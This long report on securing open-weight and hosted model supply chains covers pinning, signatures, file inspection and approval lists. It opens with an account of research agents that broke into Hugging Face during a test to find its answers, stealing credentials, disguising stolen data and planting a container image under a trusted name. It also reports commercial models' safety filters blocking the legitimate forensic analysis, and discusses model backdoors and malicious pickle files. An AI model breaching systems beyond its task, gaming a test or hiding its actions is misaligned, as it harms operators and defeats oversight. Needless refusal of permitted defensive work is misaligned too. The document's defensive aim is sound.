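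When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The August report attributes most of the attack to the unnamed model, which it describes as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The report concedes that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. On 27 June, for example, staff had traced suspicious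 network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the attack, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried models hosted by commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The model helped them work out how the agents had disguised their data and recover four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found.

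Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. Its customers have another reason to do this, because downloading an emergency model from a hub that may be compromised is risky. The investigators used a quantized copy published by NVIDIA, and such a copy needs its own checks beforehand.

### Whether anyone altered the public models

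Hugging Face first reported no evidence of tampering with public models. In its later timeline, it went further, saying that the agents accessed five datasets apparently connected with the test solutions and that no other public models, datasets or packages were affected.

The published evidence for this mostly concerns Hugging Face's own software. According to noze, the company's packages and container images, which are programs bundled ready to run, matched their expected digests. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary mentions a similar comparison for user-uploaded models. The agents could make some changes. They held the 14 user credentials, and OpenAI reports that they modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it that never reached the released software. However, noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. The two accounts are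 consistent only if the review described the code after the proposed change was gone.

The statement about public models is probably true. The agents wanted answers to a test, and altering other people's models would not have helped them. OpenAI could study the attack from the agents' side, and its chronology of key events includes no change to a public model. Still, the agents' aims are a weak guarantee. In OpenAI's own Artifactory service, they stored their own container image under the name of a trusted one because that might have helped them solve a task. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the image, but a hub's users have to worry about this kind of substitution.

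To check a particular model, a user needs a digest that was recorded before the intrusion and stored outside Hugging Face. If today's download matches it, nobody has altered the file since the digest was recorded. A digest from just before the intrusion may be too late, because OpenAI reports that agents in an unrelated experiment had already used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face on 26 May. The model's maker could also compare the copy on Hugging Face with its own.

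Without either comparison, the user would need Hugging Face's records of every change to the model's repository and its underlying storage, preferably reviewed by an outside investigator. Even complete records could mislead, because the agents had obtained a key that let them create valid access tokens, and a change made with a forged token could look legitimate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not fill this gap, because it examined why the agents acted as they did, not whether Hugging Face's files are intact.

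### What an attacker gains at each point

A provider is the most valuable target because an attacker who compromises it controls every customer's answers and could secretly substitute another model, while customers have no model files to examine. The July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, so the service itself was not compromised, but the incident shows that a leading provider's internal systems can be breached.

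A hub comes second because an attacker there can alter a model that thousands of organisations download, and the altered copies remain in use after the hub has removed the intruder. But the attacker does not see what those organisations ask the model, and anyone with an independent digest can detect the change. Impersonating a well-known maker's repository is easier than breaking into the hub, but it reaches only the people who are fooled.

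A router is the least valuable position for an attacker, because it exposes only its own customers' traffic and the attacker loses access when they leave. It is also by far the easiest to obtain, since an attacker can open a router and wait for customers. If a developer's agent runs commands without asking, one altered answer from a router can do as much damage as one from a compromised provider.

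## Deciding which models and providers may be used

Anyone can set up a router or upload a lookalike model, so an organisation is safer if somebody has to approve each model and provider before staff use it. The approved models and providers form an allowlist, and the organisation blocks all others. To build the allowlist, the organisation has to find out what its staff already use, give each model and provider an owner, assess it, and record the decision with a scope and an expiry date.

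### Finding what is already in use

Invoices and gateway logs show which hosted models an organisation pays for, but they miss models that someone downloaded for free. National statistics have the same gap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from the router OpenRouter showing that 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The congressional investigators who used these data warned that the figures could greatly understate real use, because a router has no billing records for models that run on a company's own machines. To find such models, an organisation can search its disks for model files, its code for model names and its network logs for connections to model hubs.

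The models inside purchased tools are easy to overlook. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding platform Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An inventory that lists only "Cursor" would not show this. The organisation should ask each supplier which models its product contains, who runs them and whether the supplier will give notice before changing them. It should ask again at renewal because the models may change. Cursor, for example, has told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models.

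Each entry on the approved list needs an owner. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report describes AI agents multiplying faster than companies can list them and keeping access after their original purpose has ended. Microsoft wants a person to answer for every agent, and the same rule makes sense for models. The owner should receive security notices about the model, review it before its approval expires, and have the authority to withdraw it.

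### What to check before approval

*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) advises organisations to treat every pretrained model as untrusted until they have validated it. The last two rows of this table apply to hosted models.

| Question | Good evidence | Reason to restrict or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the model? | The maker's own website links to the repository | A familiar model name under an unfamiliar account |
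| Who made the quantized copy? | The maker or the organisation's own staff | A stranger who gives no record of the settings |
| Is there a signature? | A valid one from an expected signer, covering every file | None, or one that covers only the weights |
| What is the file format? | One that stores weights without executable code | Pickle |
| Does the model need custom code? | It loads in standard software | Instructions to run a script from the repository |
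| What is the publisher's security record? | A contact for reports, and dated fixes for past flaws | Unanswered public warnings |
| Does the licence allow the intended use? | Terms that the legal team has read | Limits on commercial use or volume |
| Will the provider announce changes? | A contractual promise and fixed version names | A name that can point to a new version without notice |
| Does the provider use subcontractors? | A list of every company that runs the model or relays requests | Refusal to name them |

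The licence is a good thing to check first because a request can be rejected over its terms before anyone does technical work. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls the licence the threshold issue and notes that open-weight licences increasingly contain custom terms.

Few candidates will satisfy every row. Verma and Patel found that publishers rarely sign models and that existing signatures do not always cover the weights. NVIDIA is an exception. It signs each model in its NIM range of packaged models and says it audits the code and weights before release. Requiring signatures would exclude most open-weight models, so it is better to restrict the use of an unsigned model than to refuse it for that reason alone. An unidentifiable publisher or unexplained code is a good reason to refuse a model.

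Each entry in the list of approved models should name one exact file or hosted version. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and an entry that said only "Qwen" would admit them all. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, but these tests don't solve the problem because a backdoored copy of Qwen is still descended from Qwen. They also report that quantization can make current watermarks undetectable.

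For a hosted model, the list of subcontractors has to include whoever operates the machines that run the model. Airbnb says it uses a few Chinese models, and only through approved US-based service providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. This restriction is sensible, but a customer in Airbnb's position would still need to know whether those providers run the models themselves or forward the requests to another company.

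### Why downloads and likes are weak evidence

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An impostor soon published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the impostor added an instruction to run a script included with the files. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the attack was named as if it verified the files' integrity.

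The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names made of either a first name, a last name and digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and digits (153 accounts). Nobody has published a count of the real victims, and it can't be estimated from the download figure.

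Likes and downloads are easy to fake because an attacker can register accounts and download the same file repeatedly with a script. Even genuine counts show only that many people chose the model, perhaps because they saw that others had. The account name was much better evidence. OpenAI publishes the real model as openai/privacy-filter, so anyone who started from OpenAI's website would have reached the right repository.

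HiddenLayer also found six repositories under the account anthfu that contained a nearly identical script. Five had "GGUF" in their names. They looked like ordinary community copies of models such as Qwen3.6. A GGUF file normally loads in llama.cpp or Ollama without any script from the repository, so a request to run such a script should have ended the approval process.

Such files are rare among all uploads. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%. But the fake Privacy Filter was at the top of the trending list, where people look for new models, so a user's risk depends heavily on how they choose models.

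### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft published guidance, written with NVIDIA, for organisations that deploy open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced it as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

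The two companies argue that a system's risk depends not only on its openness but also on what the organisation uses the model for and what safeguards surround it, Help Net Security reports. A model could therefore be acceptable for sorting public documents but not for running commands on a production server, so an approval that doesn't specify permitted uses is too broad.

The companies also point out that closed-weight models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so the organisation has to supply the missing controls. They recommend input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, partly because an organisation can update these faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. After approval, they want organisations to watch for new variants of the model,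 changes to its repository, new forms of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Any of these is a good reason to reopen the decision before it expires.

Most of this concerns risks other than tampering, and a model with a dormant backdoor could do well in all five categories. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring these risks. It also reports that an independent index of AI model safety now uses the two companies' definitions. Such scores help an organisation compare candidates, but a good score for the maker's release does not apply to a quantized copy.

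### Whether to exclude Chinese models

Some organisations also consider excluding models by country. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report's 12 recommendations include banning such models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen argue that Beijing uses low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent, and that future models may have functions that conventional security evaluations miss.

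Companies adopt these models mainly because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through a provider, though the chairmen did not compare the cost of running models privately. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. The House Committee on Homeland Security published a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash in which the chairmen acknowledged such benefits but said these do not remove the need for safeguards suited to the risk.

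There is much less evidence of tampering. When the investigation began in April, Moolenaar asserted that the Chinese models used by Airbnb and Cursor's developer "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). Uren finds the November report vague about specific security risks and says any AI system might have hard-to-detect flaws. In August, siliconsandstudio noted in *Tech Extra The Model You Downloaded* that no public evidence established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Those models may still have been tampered with, but without confirmed cases nobody can compare how often makers in different countries tamper with their models.

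When someone alters a model after its release, evidence about the file is more useful than the maker's country. The fake Privacy Filter imitated an American model, so a ban on Chinese models would have let it through, but a check of the publisher's account would have stopped it. HiddenLayer found that the fake shared some infrastructure with an earlier campaign and may be linked to it. That campaign used malware that, according to The Hacker News (2026), has been attributed only to a Chinese hacking group. If the link is real, Chinese attackers disguised their malware as an American product.

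The chairmen's concern is stronger when the suspected attacker is the maker, because a poisoned model would still have the maker's valid signature and digests. Country of origin then matters to the extent that a government might pressure the company, but it is weak evidence because it is the same for good and bad models from that country. F5's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, object that makers of Chinese models mostly do not disclose their training data, but add that models from other countries have security limitations too. An organisation that fears pressure on a maker could reasonably keep that maker's models away from its most sensitive work without banning them everywhere.

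Moolenaar warned that Chinese companies could hand customers' data to their government, which is a good reason not to send confidential requests to a provider under Chinese jurisdiction. It is a much weaker reason to avoid downloaded weights. The think tank CSIS, cited by siliconsandstudio, points out that a model does not automatically send data to its maker when someone else runs it.

Government contractors may have to consider a model's country of origin regardless of the technical evidence. Mint reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems, and the chairmen want wider restrictions that would cover contractors. Cursor gave "geopolitical risk" as its reason for considering a change. An organisation that excludes a model on these grounds should record the reason as legal or business, so nobody mistakes the exclusion for a security finding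 or skips the file checks on a domestic model.

DoorDash, which has authorised several families of Chinese models, told the committees that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes and permits only secure file formats. It also treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Those precautions would be worth taking with a model from any country.

### A worked decision

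Suppose a customer-support team wants to summarise complaints on a workstation that cannot hold the full-precision Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team asks for bartowski's four-bit copy, which many other people use. The model's owner might record this decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | bartowski's four-bit GGUF copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to summarise complaints |
| Owner | Head of support systems |
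| Original publisher | Alibaba, through its own Hugging Face account |
| Maker of the copy | A volunteer with no contract and no duty to announce changes |
| Integrity | Open risk: no signature from Alibaba covers this file, and outside researchers could not rebuild it exactly |
| Format and code | GGUF; no custom code; chat template needs inspection |
| Popularity | Not considered |
| Decision | Restricted: trial on one isolated machine, with invented complaints and no tools; refused for customer data |
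| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |
| Reopen early if | The file or its repository changes, or someone reports a flaw in the copy or in llama.cpp |
| Next step | Use Alibaba's own four-bit copy if it offers one; otherwise build one from its full-precision release |

The restriction exists because the file's origin is unclear, though nobody has shown that the file is malicious. A few hours' work would get the team a copy with a clearer origin, so there is little reason to accept that uncertainty for customer data.

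If the team builds its own copy and the file passes inspection and testing, the owner could approve it for six months of use on real complaints. The model would still have no access to tools or the network, because Alibaba's release could contain a backdoor that only quantization activates. If the team had asked for one of anthfu's copies, the owner should have refused even a trial, because those repositories contained an unexplained script.

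### Where to enforce the list

A written list of permitted models doesn't prevent people from downloading others. Security Arsenal, a security company, recommends treating downloaded weights like executable programs and requiring approval before they enter production. Four technical controls can enforce such a rule, but people can accidentally bypass each one.

An internal mirror is a store of approved files from which the organisation's machines load their models. Many programs download a missing model from the public hub by default, so a new machine may bypass the mirror if someone forgets a setting. A mirror that automatically fetches whatever a user requests makes everything on the hub available, approved or not.

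The gateway likewise refuses requests to unlisted hosted models. A developer can bypass it by testing with a personal access key and leaving the key in the finished program. Purchased tools may also bypass it by contacting their provider directly. The gateway's own fallback setting can send requests to an unapproved provider when the usual one fails.

Network rules can catch many of these mistakes by letting only the mirror reach model hubs and only the gateway reach providers. They often don't apply to a laptop at home or a cloud account that another department opened. They also can't distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one when a provider serves both at the same address.

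A deployment check inspects an application before release and rejects it if it uses an unlisted model. The check misses experiments because nobody formally deploys them, and some gradually become tools that colleagues depend on. An application that chooses its model while running can also pass the check and later load an unlisted model. If the check compares only names, it will accept an altered file under an approved name, so it should compare the file's digest with the one in the approval record.

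The system should also enforce expiry dates, or temporary approvals will become permanent. It should warn the owner some weeks ahead and block the model if nobody renews the approval. A block without warning could stop a working service, and staff who have been through that will be tempted to keep a private copy of the model.

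## Pinning the exact version with hashes and signatures

An organisation can approve one version of a model and still run another, because most programs request models from a hub by name and the files behind a name can change. Pinning prevents this by configuring the organisation's systems to accept only one version, identified by a digest or by a revision that nobody can alter.

### Why a name is not a version

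A model's name on Hugging Face, such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, consists of the publisher's account and a title. An example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* loads Llama 2 by such a name without specifying a version, so the program fetches whatever is newest on the repository's main branch.

Every change to a repository creates a commit, a saved state with its own 40-character identifier. The label "main" points to the newest commit. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that after a new commit, the next program to request "main" gets the new files. Nobody on the user's side has to approve the change. Ollama's "latest" label works in much the same way.

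A repository's owner can delete a tag such as "v1.0" and recreate it for different files, using commands listed in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. The commit identifier is a better pin. It is a hash of the repository's contents and history, so the owner cannot attach it to other files.

### Names that others could take over

Researchers at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model under the old model's name (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*).

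If the publisher disappears, programs that use the model stop working, which warns their owners. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody updates them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

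Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, which let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face. Several listed models no longer had a publisher, although a green mark showed that Google had verified they could be deployed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed it, they could run commands in the model's container. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained the endpoint's permissions, which could offer a way into a customer's other Azure systems.

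Google's model hub, Kaggle, also offered vulnerable models. Thousands of open-source projects on GitHub referred to names that anyone could claim, sometimes in default settings or example notebooks where a reviewer would be unlikely to look. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. When Saraf and Balassiano published their work that September, they still considered anyone who loads models by name alone at risk. They demonstrated the attack on their own deployments and did not report anyone else using it.

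A pinned commit protects against the takeover because the attacker's repository does not contain that commit, so the request fails. That failure would still stop the service, which is why the organisation also needs its own copy of the files.

### From a name to a signed manifest

The following procedure turns a model's name into a set of files that the organisation can recognise later.

1. Find the publisher's account through the publisher's own website and look up the current commit. Record all 40 characters, since Hugging Face does not accept the shortened seven-character form.
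2. Download the whole repository from that commit, once.
3. Compute a SHA-256 digest for every file, including the small ones.
4. Write the digests into a manifest with the model's name, the commit and the date. Sign the manifest with a key that is not kept on any machine that stores or runs models.
5. Copy everything to internal storage that the model servers can read but not change.
6. Inspect and test the stored files, not a fresh download.
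7. At every deployment and every load, check the signature and recompute the digests. Refuse to start if a file differs, is missing or is not on the list.

Downloading the whole repository in one operation matters most when the user specifies a branch name. According to an answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Hugging Face's whole-repository download looks up the commit once and takes every file from it, but some single-file downloads do not. If the branch is updated between those single-file downloads, the user could end up with new weights and an old template.

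Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that large files have SHA-256 digests, while ordinary small files, which usually include templates and configuration, have SHA-1 hashes. Since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a malicious publisher could in theory prepare a harmless template and a harmful one that share a hash. The attack is difficult, and software can detect its known forms, but computing SHA-256 digests for these files takes little time and avoids the risk.

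The command `hf cache verify` compares downloaded files with the hub's checksums, which is a good way to find a damaged download. By default it only warns about missing or extra files, unless the user adds two options that turn those warnings into errors. It cannot replace the manifest, because the checksums come from the hub itself.

The download tool's cache is also a poor place for long-term storage, because one of the tool's cleanup commands deletes every revision that no branch or tag points to. That can include a version downloaded by its commit identifier.

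Teams often get step 6 wrong by testing "main" on Monday and letting the production server download "main" again on Friday, when it may point to a different model.

Checking hashes at every load takes little time. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing the 15 gigabytes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct takes half a minute. The check should run immediately before loading, and the files should be on storage that the server cannot write to. Otherwise, an intruder could swap a file between the check and the load.

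### One changed byte

Suppose an approved model consists of five files. An intruder on the server opens the chat template and changes `!=` ("is not equal to") to `==` ("is equal to") in one condition. This reverses the condition, so the model may no longer receive the organisation's standing instructions. The file's length does not change. At the next load, the check gives this result (the digests are invented, and shortened from 64 characters to eight).

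| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest at load |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 7c1e09af | 7c1e09af |
| weights-2.safetensors | e4580b2d | e4580b2d |
| config.json | 19d3c67b | 19d3c67b |
| tokenizer.json | a06f42c8 | a06f42c8 |
| chat_template.jinja | 5b92de10 | c83417fe |

The server does not start, and it reports the template as the cause. If the intruder also writes the new digest into the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and the intruder does not have the key to sign the manifest again.

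The intruder might instead leave all five files alone and add a sixth that the program will use instead of one of them. A check that looks only at listed files would miss it. NVIDIA uses the same kind of signature for agent skills (packages of instructions and files for AI agents), and its *Signing agent skills* recommends strict verification in production, so that unsigned additions cause a failure. None of this helps if the intruder can replace the program that does the checking, so a separate system should start that program from a pinned copy.

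### What a pin on the weights misses

In this example, a check of only the two weight files would have passed. Several other things also determine how a model behaves, and some are not in its repository.

| Part | What a change could do | How to pin it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Add, drop or reverse instructions before the model reads them | List it in the manifest |
| Tokenizer | Turn the same text into different units, or the model's output into different words | List it in the manifest |
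| Configuration | Change default settings or name other code to load | List it in the manifest |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model | Add behaviour that the main model lacks | Give it its own commit and digests |
| Remote code, which the program downloads with the model | Run commands on the server | Avoid it, or review it and store a copy |
| Inference software | Change how the model reads requests or what it returns | Pin its container image by digest |
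| Launch settings | Replace the template, add an adapter or allow remote code | Keep them in the signed manifest |

With a GGUF file, one digest covers the weights, tokenizer and template together. The last four rows still need attention, because a launch setting can override the template inside the file.

Software may also ignore part of a pin. *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), listed in the public vulnerability database OSV in June 2026, reports that versions of the inference program vLLM before 0.22.0 could load code, GGUF files, image processors and some weights from the newest revision even when the operator had specified another. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, which reprints the project's advisory, gives the example of Kimi-Audio, for which vLLM took the main weights from the pinned revision but the part that processes sound from the latest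 one.

The advisory does not claim that anyone exploited the flaw, and OSV rates its severity as medium (6.5 out of 10). The flaw still undermined the main purpose of a pin, because anyone who could change the repository could change the model's behavior while the operator's records still showed the reviewed version. Those records would have misled anyone investigating an incident or trying to return to an earlier version.

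Loading from a verified local folder with the network switched off avoids this kind of failure. It also tests whether the manifest is complete, because a server that cannot start without the network depends on a file that nobody has pinned.

### Copies that the organisation quantizes itself

The support team in the earlier example had to build its own four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It needs one manifest for Alibaba's files and another for its own copy. The second manifest should also record how the team made the copy, so that a colleague can repeat the work on another machine. If the two copies match, a compromise of one build machine is much less of a worry.

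Liu and Tsai show what such a record has to contain. Only 19 of the 198 popular repositories they examined stated which release of llama.cpp the publisher had used. Even with the release known, their rebuilt four-bit files matched the published ones only after they also supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each block of weights. Many quantizers also use a calibration file, which records the weights that matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file, it did not match the original, so the team should keep the original and list its digest.

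The compiler setting controls rounding when the program multiplies and adds. With one value of this setting, Liu and Tsai got identical bytes on every platform they tested, and perplexity rose by only 0.06%. That value is not llama.cpp's default, so the team has to set it themselves.

An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that scattered changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary differences between build environments, and that a targeted edit could escape their statistical test altogether. The BadEngram attack changed less than 0.02% of the weights.

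### Signatures from publishers

An organisation can sign its own manifest to show that the files have not changed since it downloaded them, but only the publisher can show that they were correct at that point. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common format for publishers' signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed manifest stored in a separate file, which leaves the model's files unchanged. A publisher can sign with a company certificate, with a plain key or through Sigstore, a system for signing software.

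With Sigstore, signers don't have to guard a secret key for years. They log in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, which verifiers consult. The log is public, and anyone can check that nobody has removed or rewritten an entry. If an attacker signs a model as IBM, the log will contain an entry that IBM did not make, but IBM will notice it only if it monitors the log.

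To verify a model, the user specifies whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to require the signer identity granite.preview@ibm.com.

Signatures are still rare, and Verma and Patel report that few users or platforms enforce checksums either, though they give no count. NVIDIA and IBM sign their own models. HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the signing format, says that NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. These examples leave out most of the models that people download from Hugging Face.

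Signing would spread faster if it were automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model during upload under the uploader's identity, with no extra work for publishers. Such a signature shows only which account uploaded the model, so an attacker with a stolen upload credential, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, would get one too. OpenSSF therefore goes too far in concluding that a "signed" status confirms a model's authenticity.

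### How each check can fail

An altered model can pass some of these checks, so it helps to know what each would miss.

| Failure | What the user sees | What could still reveal or block the model |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised hub supplies an altered file and a matching digest | The digests match | A digest from the publisher's own site or from an earlier download; the publisher's signature |
| An attacker steals a signing key or takes over the signer's account | The signature is valid | An unexpected entry in the transparency log; an existing pin |
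| The publisher signs a poisoned model | Every check passes | Inspection and behavioural tests |

A stolen signing key is more serious than a compromised hub because an attacker can use the key to sign any number of new models, and every user who relies on signatures alone will accept them. An organisation that has pinned a version is safe until it upgrades, since the attacker's file has a different digest. To stay safe after upgrading, it needs a way to stop trusting the signer. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves decisions about trust to the user of a model, partly so that a company can quickly remove a compromised signer from its own rules without waiting for the hub or the publisher to act.

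When the publisher signs a poisoned model, a pin preserves the backdoor, because the organisation will load the same bad file every time. But the pin also records exactly which file was used. If researchers later announce that a file is poisoned, an organisation with manifests can search them for the file's digest and learn within minutes which servers have loaded it.

### Dated versions of hosted models

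A customer of a hosted model has no files to hash, so the nearest equivalent to a pin is a dated model name. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and under the plain name gpt-4o, which it could point to a newer version.

A dated model name is a promise by the provider, and the customer cannot confirm it with a digest. The promise may cover only the weights, leaving the provider free to change everything else that affects the answers. Attestation can provide better evidence where a provider offers it.

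Dated names are still worth using because they prevent the most common surprise, an announced upgrade that nobody in the organisation noticed. The gateway can refuse undated names and log the requested and returned names. The contract should state exactly what the provider will keep unchanged. If requests pass through a router, the organisation should also pin the provider behind it, because two providers may run the same open-weight model differently.

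### What pinning costs

Pinning a version blocks fixes as well as harmful changes. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), listed in January 2026, describes a flaw in vLLM with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. When the server started, vLLM could run code from a model's repository without checking the setting that is supposed to permit this. An organisation that had pinned an old version of vLLM would have remained exposed.

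Pinned model files would have given it some protection, since an attacker could not have added code to a verified local copy. But it would have been exposed again as soon as somebody tried a new model on the same software. The model and the inference software should therefore have separate pins and upgrade schedules, so that the software can get prompt security fixes even if the model stays the same for a year.

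Installing updates too quickly is also risky. A company that waited a day before installing routine updates would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. Security fixes shouldn't wait as long. Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that attackers may act on the same vulnerability reports as defenders and advise companies to assess and reduce the risk promptly. A reasonable policy is to hold routine releases for several days and give security fixes a short review on the day they appear.

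Retirement mainly affects hosted models, because a provider can withdraw a dated version and give customers a deadline to move to another. A downloaded model remains available for as long as the organisation keeps it, though newer inference software may eventually stop supporting it.

### Upgrading and going back

Suppose Alibaba publishes a corrected chat template for the support team's model. The owner downloads the new commit into a separate folder, writes a manifest and compares it with the old manifest. Only the template and perhaps the description should have changed. If the weights have changed too and Alibaba has not mentioned it, the owner should stop and ask why.

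The owner then reads the template changes line by line. The team's GGUF file contains the template, so the team has to build a new copy and run the same tests on the old and new versions. The team doesn't update llama.cpp at the same time, because if the summaries got worse, nobody would know whether the model or the software was responsible.

A second person reviews the results and signs the new manifest, so one stolen account is not enough to put an altered model into service. The team sends a tenth of the complaints to the new version for a week before moving the rest.

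Rolling back to the previous model should be quick. The team keeps that model with the software image and launch settings it ran with, because it may behave differently in a new environment than it did in testing. To roll back, the team points the servers at the old manifest, and the servers verify and load the old files as usual. Teams should practise this before they need it, since a deleted file or an expired certificate can otherwise turn a five-minute change into a long outage.

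An old manifest's signature remains valid even after someone discovers a flaw in the version it describes. An intruder, or an engineer in a hurry, could therefore restore a vulnerable model and pass every check. To prevent this, the organisation needs to keep a list of withdrawn versions and have its servers check it each time they load a model. Customers of a hosted model can roll back only while the provider still offers the earlier version, so they should test its successor well before the retirement date.

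## Inspecting model files before loading them

A file with the right digest can still contain malicious code or a poisoned template, so an organisation should inspect a model before any working machine loads it. The necessary checks depend mainly on the weights' file format.

| Format | Does loading run code by design? | Where is the chat template? | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | In a separate file | Everything; it is better to refuse the file |
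| Safetensors | No | In a separate file | The code, configuration and template that come with the weights |
| GGUF | No | Inside the file | The template, and any data outside the weights |

### Pickle and safetensors

Python programs use pickle to save an object and rebuild it later. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of those instructions call Python functions. Ordinary objects need these calls, for example to turn stored numbers back into an array. But the file specifies which function to call, so a malicious file can specify one that runs commands on the machine, and Python will call it while the model is loading.

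On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that posed as Qwen2 and, when loaded, opened a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 describes finding and reporting the model three days later, after which it disappeared from the site.

Safetensors removes this danger from the weights because its files contain no instructions to execute. Each file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers. The loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, which makes it hard to hide anything after the weights.

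The other files in the repository can still be dangerous. If a model has an unusual design, its configuration may name a Python file that the loading program has to run. The chat template is in a separate text file that anyone who republishes the model can edit. A repository described as "safetensors only" may contain both files, because that description usually refers only to the weights.

An organisation that needs a model that is available only as a pickle file can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and then wipe the machine. The conversion has to load the pickle, so any malicious code in it will run on that machine and could alter the weights before they are saved. But the converted file will not contain the code.

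### Malicious files that a scanner missed

Hugging Face scans pickle files for calls to dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not marked as unsafe, and named the evasion technique nullifAI. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the models opened a reverse shell on infected systems.

The scanner and Python had interpreted the same files differently. A scanner has to predict what another program will do with a file, and an attacker can look for files where the prediction is wrong. Fixing one mismatch leaves others for attackers to find. Scanning is still worthwhile because it catches careless attackers, but refusing all pickle files is much safer because it doesn't depend on recognising the malicious part.

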